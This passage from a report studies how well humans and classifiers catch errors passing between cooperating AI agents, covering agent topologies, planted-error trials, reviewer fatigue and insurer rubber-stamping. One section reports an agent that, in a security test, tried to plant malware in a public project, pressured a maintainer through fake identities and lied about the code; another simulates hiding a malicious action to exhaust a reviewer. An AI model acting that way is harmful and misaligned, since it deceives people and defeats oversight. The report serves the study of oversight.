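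A human who forwards messages without reading them is in much the same position as that lead. The final step passes through one place, but the relevant message still doesn't affect that step.

Clear instructions can sometimes improve results more than a coordinator does. In a third setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 agents that could message each other booked the patient in time, and rebooked the person they displaced, in 70.5 percent of cases, compared with 84.3 percent for a coordinator. The messaging team's rate rose to 95.3 percent when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to settle for an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Before these instructions were added, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without a messaging channel (81.0 percent) than with one (69.5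 percent) in the runs that allow a comparison, though teams without the channel could still read shared patient notes.

### Agreement that corrects nothing

Agents can also adopt each other's mistakes, much as the four reviewers at Jackowski's business accepted claims repeated in earlier documents. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, attribute this mainly to how agents are connected. They gave four agents different roles, such as risk manager or consumer advocate, and had them assess 5,760 invented credit applications. In a chain, each agent read all the earlier opinions before giving its own, and the last agent decided.

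The small models in these chains agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected about 20 percent of errors, while the large ones agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent. The effect of the order is better evidence that the agents were deferring to each other than their agreement is, because copies of one model might all have reached the same decision separately. With the same agents and the same applications, a large Llama model approved between 71.5 and 93.2 percent depending on the order of the four agents, and a small Llama model approved between 36.4 and 95.4 percent. Bajaj and colleagues report narrower ranges elsewhere in the paper, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

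In the hub design, four agents gave their opinions separately and an AI judge combined them, so the order of the agents could no longer affect the result. With a small model as judge, the system approved 98.3 percent of all applications, including 95 percent of those from people with low credit scores. With a large model as judge, it approved 75 percent of applicants with low scores and 90 percent of those with high scores. The hub removed errors caused by the agents' order, but its decisions then depended on how good the judge was.

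Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the way agents are connected determines safety more than the models do. Their results don't fully support this, since a better model made the same hub much more useful. They also didn't test a mesh, used models from 2024, and studied only credit decisions.

The experiment does suggest one way a human router could use their position in the middle. If the charity had two research agents, the router could ask both for the heat-pump figure without telling either what the other had found. In a mesh, the second agent might see the first agent's 34 percent before it looked at the table. But the router has to keep the answers apart deliberately, because forwarding the first one straight away would recreate the chain.

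### When the hub is the only path

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced one false claim into a team of agents. The claim eventually reached all the agents in a hub layout and 98 percent of those in a mesh, and it spread faster through the hub. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), errors built up steadily in a chain but more slowly in both a hub and a mesh. Neither result shows a clear advantage for the hub over the mesh in containing errors.

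A hub can also lose information that a mesh would have preserved. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped or damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs. Despite these faults, teams with a flat layout completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 3.2 percent for hierarchies and 3.3 percent for chains. Nearly all of the difference arose at the last handoff, where one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In the flat layout, the receiving agent could often get the evidence by another path.

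These were faults in delivery, not in any agent's reasoning. A human router could cause similar ones by leaving out a sentence when restating a message, or by holding a message and forgetting it. Messages with missing parts were especially hard to detect, and 76.2 percent of the failures they caused gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

The charity could reduce this risk by giving the writing agent read-only access to the council table. The agent would then have a second way to see the evidence, and all its messages would still go through the router.

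### What a person would need at the hub

A person in the middle has the same position as these AI hubs, but not necessarily the same strengths or weaknesses. Any router can withhold a message or become a bottleneck, because messages pass through it. The other benefits came from checking the work, knowing about the whole job and having the power to change the result. An AI hub without those did little good, and agents elsewhere in the team could sometimes supply them.

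A person might contain errors better than the sepsis team's manager, which ran on the same model as its coders and may have shared their blind spots. But a person who only reads and routes messages might do worse, because they couldn't run the program on hundreds of patient records or rewrite any part of it, as the safety lead could. The hub's expertise may matter less than it seems. In a smaller web-search experiment by Kim and colleagues, a team's success depended more on the helpers' capability than on the orchestrator's. However, that experiment measured whether teams found the information, so it doesn't show that a weak hub can catch a strong agent's mistakes.

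The charity could also give its editor the safety lead's job and let the agents write to each other. The editor would require in advance a source for every figure, compare the finished page with the council table, and have the authority to change or block it. The sepsis experiment supports that role more directly than it supports reading every message. An editor who relays the messages would have to be responsible for the page's accuracy as well as for keeping the messages moving.

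## Whether human reviewers catch the errors that pass through them

A person who relays messages between agents slows them down, and the delay is worthwhile only if the person stops a good share of the errors. No published trial appears to have tested this directly by placing a person between cooperating AI agents and counting the errors that person let through. The nearest evidence comes from a scientist who worked in a team of agents, programmers who approved an agent's commands or checked its code, and teaching experts who checked an AI's ratings. In the three experiments where researchers planted errors, people caught about 14, 39 and 44 percent of them.

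### A scientist in a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a human router on record. In three experiments lasting more than 50 hours in total, one scientist and a team of AI agents used X-rays to map samples made of tiny crystals. A lead agent turned the scientist's aims into tasks for specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and charted the results.

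The agents also wrote to each other directly, so the scientist wasn't a router. The system kept every message, and Luthra and colleagues had an AI model use the record to work out who made, noticed and fixed each error. The scientist noticed 12 percent of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third.

These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed, so the scientist's catch rate across all errors was probably lower. But the agents often found an error first, and the scientist might otherwise have found some of those later.

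The scientist caught one error by looking at a chart. The lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist saw that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. One of the specialist agents then found the fault in its own program. Someone relaying the messages without checking the data would have seen only a correct setting and a confirmation. The scientist also noticed that the measurements were drifting towards the wrong one of two crystal structures, and that the analysis had reported orientations where the data had no valid peak.

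The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a number off by a factor of ten. A person relaying messages between agents would make similar mistakes, and agents that see only those messages might not be able to catch them.

In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a system whose agents send each other no direct messages. The agents develop economic theories by reading and writing files in a shared workspace, and a person decides at certain checkpoints whether the work continues, goes back or stops. Two evaluators compared its manuscripts on five tasks with those from an ordinary session with the same model, without knowing which was which. Both preferred the new system's manuscripts in four tasks and the ordinary session's in one. The average severity of failures was 1.16 with the new system, down from 1.58 with the ordinary session.

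This is encouraging for putting a person between agents, but the system also has nine AI checks that report problems for the person to rule on. In the task with the largest improvement, the agents' own checks had found a false claim that a market was a monopoly and an error about who gains from a policy. Zhu and colleagues can't separate the person's contribution from that of the checks, and five tasks are very few. They also chose not to put a person after every stage, because they consider the researcher's attention the scarce resource.

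In *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), astronomers similarly approved or changed each milestone before an orchestrator assigned the work to specialists. This case study of one project shows that the arrangement is workable, but not how many errors it stops.

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people read and edited the messages of a five-agent team, much as a human router would. But they knew the team had failed, and the researchers had shown them the right answer beside the wrong one. Unlike a router, they didn't have to suspect a problem before looking for it.

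*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. A person reading the same record might have stopped the failure if they had recognised the evidence among everything else the agents wrote.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, though it concerns humans who approve an agent's actions rather than humans who relay messages between agents. Claude Code has traditionally asked its user before running a command that might do harm. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to run the command, and Anthropic tested whether this was at least as safe as asking the user.

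A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

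The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6 percent. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

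If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped about 5 percent of the 116 commands the classifier let through, well below their average, perhaps because those commands looked harmless to everybody. This weakens one of the better arguments for a human router, that a person may notice what every model misses.

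The testers also got worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic thinks many people click through by reflex, which the trial makes plausible. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission prompts.

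When Claude presents a plan for approval, however, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan describes in ordinary language what Claude intends to do, and the user usually knows what they wanted. Some messages between agents are more like plans than commands. If the charity's writing agent proposed a page for landlords, the editor would notice at once that the page was meant for tenants. The 39 percent rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they find mistakes, because people also reject sound plans when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. Nobody has measured how many faulty plans they accept.

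Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been working on different things. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

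### How far the trial carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers interrupt it less, because they get more done. It also designed the comparison and published the result in an announcement of the product that the result favoured. This conflict of interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but it's hard to see how it could explain a gap as wide as 13.6 versus 89 percent. With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain the gap either.

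The testers' situation matters more. They weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them, and they were presumably keen to finish. Someone protecting their own company's files might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The test also favored the classifier, because Anthropic built it to block commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Its results vary with the material. In an earlier test, it let through about 17 percent of "overeager" actions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, got 12 percent of its synthetic attacks past the classifier before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes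 changes to live systems themselves.

The trial's largest gap as evidence about human routers is that nobody planted a wrong but plausible statement, such as the charity's heat-pump figure. Anyone who understands a dangerous command can see the danger on the screen, but they can't tell that a plausible figure is wrong just by reading it. The trial also gives no count of the safe commands that testers refused.

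### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied errors more like that one in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They asked 36 people who knew Python to build small functions with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others it failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, a mistake the tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

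In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it silently ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the others got lost:

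| Step | Defects remaining |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by other means, one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

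People most often failed at the first step, finding evidence of the defect. They relied on the compulsory tests alone in only six cases, but in 23 others their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. When people had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

That result is encouraging for the charity. If the research agent had to send the table row with every figure, the router would start from the third step and could see 3.4 beside 34. The real rate would probably be lower than 30 in 35, since most of these people were looking for problems and knew what their test was for. A router who receives a table row with every message may also stop reading the rows.

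Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company would do better to choose a router who knows the subject than one who knows the tools.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would therefore learn little by asking a router whether the messages were in order. The time participants spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

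The share of defects fixed rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three. Participants saw how their first three solutions turned out before they started the last three. One said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap in the later ones. Practice may also have helped.

All these figures depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the refund task and 8 percent in another. The average of 39 percent fairly summarizes this set of tasks, but a different set could easily have produced 20 or 60 percent. Users of a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also missed small but consequential errors, so the problem isn't limited to code.

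### Experts who had already made up their minds

In both of those experiments, people saw the machine's work before forming their own opinion. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience first rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten points, including factual accuracy, examples and pace. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings.

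Dong and colleagues altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but didn't tell them that some scores had been altered. They kept only the 26 planted errors that a viewer could detect from the video itself.

The experts disagreed clearly with a planted error 44 percent of the time. They caught 29 percent of scores that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. They also objected to 10 percent of the AI's sound scores.

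This is the only one of the three experiments with a measured rate of false alarms, which matter a great deal for a router. Suppose the charity's agents send 200 messages, of which ten are wrong. A router with the experts' rates would stop four or five of the wrong messages and also hold up 19 of the 190 correct ones, so about four in five of the held messages would be fine. After a week of this, the agents' users might ask the router to be less strict, which would let more errors through.

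The experts seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI's score was sound (17 percent of the time) or planted (21 percent). Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. But an expert who distrusts the AI's score and keeps their own has done the right thing. A router has no rating of their own to fall back on. If they doubt a message but forward it anyway, the next agent gets the error without learning of the doubts.

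The AI sometimes caught errors that all the experts missed. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. A person relaying messages between agents will let through errors they lack the knowledge to recognize, however carefully they read.

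### How much of this is automation bias?

People often blame automation bias for results like these. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", including the supervisor's loss of practice. Later researchers found that people monitor a system less when it is reliable, which they called complacency, and that people may defer to its recommendations instead of looking for information themselves. How far they do so depends on the system's reliability, their trust in it and their workload.

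A reviewer can miss the same error through complacency, by not looking, or through automation bias, by looking but believing the machine. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* show automation bias more clearly. They ran tests, reread the code and questioned the agent, but many of them then relied on evidence that came from the machine itself. They accepted a passing test as proof, though the instructions had said that it wasn't, or accepted the agent's assurance about its own code.

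Trust also seems to return quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The smaller group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It fits what one regular AI user told them in an interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If agents are right 95 percent of the time, a router sees about 19 good messages for each bad one, so trust has plenty of time to rebuild.

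Automation bias explains much less of what happened with the teaching experts. In at least 79 percent of cases, they kept the rating they had already given despite a planted error. Forming an opinion first probably protected them. They still failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but some may have thought the altered scores were defensible. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately even before they saw the AI's scores.

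Anthropic's trial doesn't show why 910 testers approved a dangerous command. Some may have trusted Claude, others may not have read the prompt, and others may have read it without knowing what the command did. An employer would need to know which, because better training would help only the last group.

### A malicious change that people stopped

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from an AI agent's attack on real people in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing how well models could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. These are the same tests in which copies of Mythos 5 left messages for each other in public code repositories.

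In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed that the proposed change would install malware and warned the maintainer. The agent then rewrote the code to look harmless and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It also used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found the change helpful. Demir didn't know that the accounts belonged to an AI and began to doubt the original finding. Demir then ran the code in a sandbox, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.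 The maintainer closed the request.

Demir and the maintainer did what supporters of a human router hope people will do. Demir understood the code, the maintainer had the authority to refuse it, and neither gave way under pressure. AISI's staff hadn't been watching and learned of the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, when security software flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system.

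One success doesn't establish a catch rate, though, and the reviewers had favorable conditions. The code came from a stranger, and maintainers of public software have learned to be wary of strangers. Anyone could read the proposed change, so the maintainer didn't have to catch it alone. Demir could take as long as the question needed and had a sandbox and an AI model to test it with. The charity's router would read messages from the charity's own agents, with nobody else checking them and the next agent waiting. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, when a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

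The experiments used planted commands, defects and scores, so none of them tested what happens when an agent argues back. In this case the agent did, and it argued well enough to shake someone who was right. A router who holds back a message may also face an agent that explains, politely and at length, why the message should go through. The maintainer could close the request without winning the argument, and a router would need the same freedom.

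### From catch rates to failed jobs

Suppose ten agents each contribute one piece of work to a job, each piece has a 5 percent chance of containing an error, and a single surviving error spoils the result. Every piece passes through a hub that catches a share *d* of the errors. The chance that a given piece still contains an error after the hub is 0.05(1 − *d*). All ten pieces are sound with probability (1 − 0.05(1 − *d*))¹⁰, so the job fails with probability

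1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − *d*))¹⁰.

The table puts the measured catch rates into this formula.

| At the hub | Catch rate (*d*) | Jobs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 40% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 39% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 36% |
| Programmers with silent defects | 39% | 26% |
| Teaching experts with planted scores | 44% | 25% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 5% |

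A human router who performed like the average tester would keep about four jobs in every hundred from failing. To halve the number of failures, the router would have to catch about 56 percent of the errors. Of the groups in these experiments, only the seven advanced programmers reached that rate, by a small margin.

Larger teams need a hub that catches a much larger share of errors. With 100 agents and a catch rate of 89 percent, 42 percent of jobs would fail, slightly more than with ten agents and nobody at the hub. If the catch rate were 13.6 percent, about 99 percent would fail. Whoever sat at the hub, a company with that many agents would have to reduce errors at their source or make sure that a single error couldn't spoil the result.

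The formula assumes that the agents err independently. If they all run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, which would concentrate errors in fewer jobs. In the extreme case, where either all ten agents are wrong or none is, only 5 percent of jobs would fail without a hub. The formula also ignores that real jobs can survive some errors and that agents sometimes correct mistakes made by earlier agents. Both would lower the failure rates, leaving fewer failures for the hub to prevent.

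The formula makes other assumptions that make the hub look more effective than it would be. It assumes that the hub sees every error, but some faults appear only when the pieces are combined, as with the program that sent sepsis patients home. It also assumes that whoever catches an error corrects it without adding a new one, and that the catch rate stays the same from the first message to the last, which it didn't for Anthropic's testers. Finally, it ignores false alarms, though a router with the teaching experts' false-alarm rate would hold up about one sound piece of work in every job of ten pieces.

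The weakest step is applying a catch rate measured on one kind of error to another kind. A person who stops 13.6 percent of dangerous commands might stop a larger share of wrong figures in a subject they know well, or a smaller share if the figures look ordinary. The same caution applies to the classifier's 89 percent, which accounts for the strong result in the last row of the table. The classifier blocks destructive commands, so it would not stop a message wrongly stating that 34 percent of homes have a heat pump. To measure the catch rate for errors like that one, the charity would have to plant wrong figures in its agents' messages and count how many the router, or a monitor, stopped.

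## What happens to review when the volume grows

Anthropic's testers had only one session, yet they stopped fewer dangerous commands as it went on. A human router would face similar requests every working day, and each agent the company added would send more of them.

### How reading turns into rubber-stamping

Suppose the charity's agents send 200 messages in an eight-hour day, and four of them contain a serious mistake. The router has 144 seconds for each message, which is enough to read it and sometimes to check a figure. If the charity adds agents until there are 2,000 messages a day, the router has about 14 seconds for each. That leaves no time to open the council table, so the router can only judge whether a message sounds plausible.

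Time pressure is only part of the problem. A router who forwarded all 200 messages unread would make the right decision 196 times. Skimming saves the router time immediately, and the errors it misses show up later, usually in someone else's work, where the router may never hear of them.

When the router holds a message, they immediately have to work out what seems wrong, look for evidence and write back, while the next agent waits. If the router raises false alarms as often as the teaching experts did, most of that effort will be unnecessary. The router's doubts will also be mistaken more often as the agents become more reliable.

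Messages that don't need checking also take the reviewer's attention away from those that do. Reid and colleagues warn that after repeated requests, reviewers can scrutinize each one less, until they approve them automatically.

### A model of limited attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models this. A program called a guard gives each action an agent proposes a risk score, *s*, from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, *θ*, the action goes ahead without review. Otherwise the guard escalates it to a person, who decides. A lower threshold sends more actions to the person.

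The reviewer's load, *ℓ*, is the number of actions they have had to review so far, and their capacity, *C*, is the number they can review before they tire. The chance that they catch a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds their capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 50 percent at the 50th request and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

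Emre Turan, who built the model, ran it on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Letting through an action that should have been blocked counted as 50 times as costly as an unnecessary escalation. If the reviewer never tired, the cheapest policy would be to escalate almost everything, because the guard couldn't reliably tell safe actions from dangerous ones. With a reviewer who tires, escalating everything lets more danger through than a middle setting does:

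| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This follows from the formula. With a capacity of 25, the first 65 requests get as much scrutiny as about 49 perfect reviews would provide, and the next 60 get as much as 12. Reviewing a harmless action early in the day tires the reviewer, so every later action gets less scrutiny.

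The result therefore depends on the order of review. If the person started with the highest risk scores, adding low-scoring actions at the end would never make things worse, because even an exhausted reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous ones. An approval queue could sometimes work this way, but a human router mostly couldn't because the agents are waiting for their messages.

This is a simulation run on scored actions, not a measurement of human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline in attention. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The labels are debatable too, because when Turan had an AI model judge the same actions in three roles, it called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Two-thirds of the actions counted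 as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the 64 and 72 percent figures are no guide to what a company should escalate. The simulation is useful for explaining why more review can make a system less safe.

An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's declining attention. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the guard escalated 88 percent of the harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with only 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it succeeded roughly 80 percent of the time, which was also its highest success rate against the stricter guard. Agents could overload a router in the same way without intending to, if they wrote as much as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

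### Two hundred messages

The charity's 200 messages allow a simpler calculation, with catch rates borrowed from Anthropic's trial. Assume that the router catches 17 percent of dangerous messages among the first 50 they read and 5 percent after that. If the four dangerous messages are spread evenly over the day, one arrives among the first 50 and three arrive later. A router who reads everything catches, on average,

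1 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 dangerous messages.

Now suppose a filter sends the router only 20 messages, including three of the four dangerous ones. The router reads all 20 while still fresh and catches, on average,

3 × 0.17 = 0.51 dangerous messages.

To be an improvement, the filter has to find at least two of the four. With two, the router would catch 0.34, barely more than by reading everything, and with one only 0.17. A filter that sends more than 50 messages has to find a larger share of the dangerous ones, because a tired router reads some of them:

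| Messages sent to the router | Share of dangerous messages the filter must find | Share that random selection would find |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | more than 47% | 10% |
| 50 | more than 47% | 25% |
| 100 | more than 73% | 50% |
| 150 | more than 89% | 75% |

Random selection never reaches the required share. On these assumptions, a company that only reduced the number of messages its router read would be less safe than one whose router read them all, even after accounting for fatigue.

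Neither arrangement protects the charity much. The router stops 8 percent of the dangerous messages when reading everything and 13 percent when using the filter, a difference of about one message every five days.

If the filter can narrow 200 messages down to 20 that include three of the four dangerous ones, the charity could hold all 20. That would stop three dangerous messages but delay 17 harmless ones. Giving the 20 to a router releases most of the harmless messages, but with a catch rate of 17 percent, most of the dangerous ones get through too. Adding the router is worthwhile only if they can tell dangerous messages from harmless ones much better than that. They might, because someone who expects three bad messages in 20 has more reason to read carefully than someone who expects one in 50. At a catch rate of 50 percent, the router would stop 1.5 of the four dangerous messages on average.

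### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Most of the messages the filter selects would still be harmless, and people can get used to dismissing its warnings. This has happened in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts.

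Van der Sijs and colleagues note that overriding an alert may often be justified. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. So neither the override rate nor the 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code shows how many real dangers people missed. But the review also lists irrelevant alerts as one reason doctors ignore warnings. A filter that sends the charity's router every message containing a number would probably have the same effect.

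### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had doctors sign off on decisions that software had prepared in bulk. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the software, called PXDX, in March 2023. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match, it went to a company doctor, called a medical director, who signed the denial.

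According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The charity's router could get through 24,000 messages in a working day at 1.2 seconds each.

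Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

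If the former employees are right, the doctors weren't opening the files, so fatigue from reading them explains very little. Cost explains more. A denial processed in the usual way could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so paying many small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. A company with thousands of agents would face the same choice between paying for more routers and letting a few approve messages in bulk.

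Careful review can also cause trouble for the reviewer. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who decided on requests for approval before treatment, a separate process from PXDX. Day kept finding errors in the files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or the wrong body part. In one file, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day says that in response to this kind of work, managers put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. This is one doctor's account, but a human router whose employer counts messages per hour would be under the same pressure.

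### What a signature is worth in court

Patients sued Cigna over its PXDX software in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*. The judge found that the plans' wording couldn't be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even have overseen the algorithm.

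At that stage a judge takes the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients could not pursue the remaining claims, because the evidence showed that Cigna hadn't used PXDX to deny their insurance claims. Two patients remain after another left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

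The two sides have been questioning witnesses, and Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked for the arguments over whether the case can become a class action to run from October 2026 to March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

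### Where developers spend their attention

Experienced developers who can choose how to oversee their agents don't try to follow everything either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the three researchers.

These developers spent most of their effort before and after the agent's work. They wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent, split the job into small tasks and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never sought out its reasoning.

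They also took shortcuts when reviewing the result. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or a passed test as proof that the code was correct. Programmers who missed silent defects had often trusted passed tests in this way. Others skimmed summaries and lists of changes. Developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to notice an error. One felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, which is weak reassurance if both agents tend to miss the same things.

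The developers saved their attention for work that mattered. They let agents run freely on prototypes, but were much stricter with code that had to fit into an established system. "I read every single line," one said of such work. After an agent fixed one fault, developers felt they had to review all of the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A router who sends a message back for correction would have to reread the whole message for the same reason.

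A person who routes messages between agents reads them while the agents are working, which is when these developers were least attentive. They could work that way partly because their tasks were small and quick, so someone overseeing a long job might have more reason to watch the agents. The interviews are also more than a year old and mainly concern how developers save effort when reviewing an agent's work, not how they divide their attention among several agents running at once.

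*ParallelPilot* (2026) addresses that second question through interviews with 14 people and a study in which 16 participants used a tool for planning, tracking and sorting the work of several coding agents. With the tool, participants finished more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track. Their sense of control didn't measurably increase, and some felt less familiar with the code. They seem to have used some of the attention they saved to run more agents.

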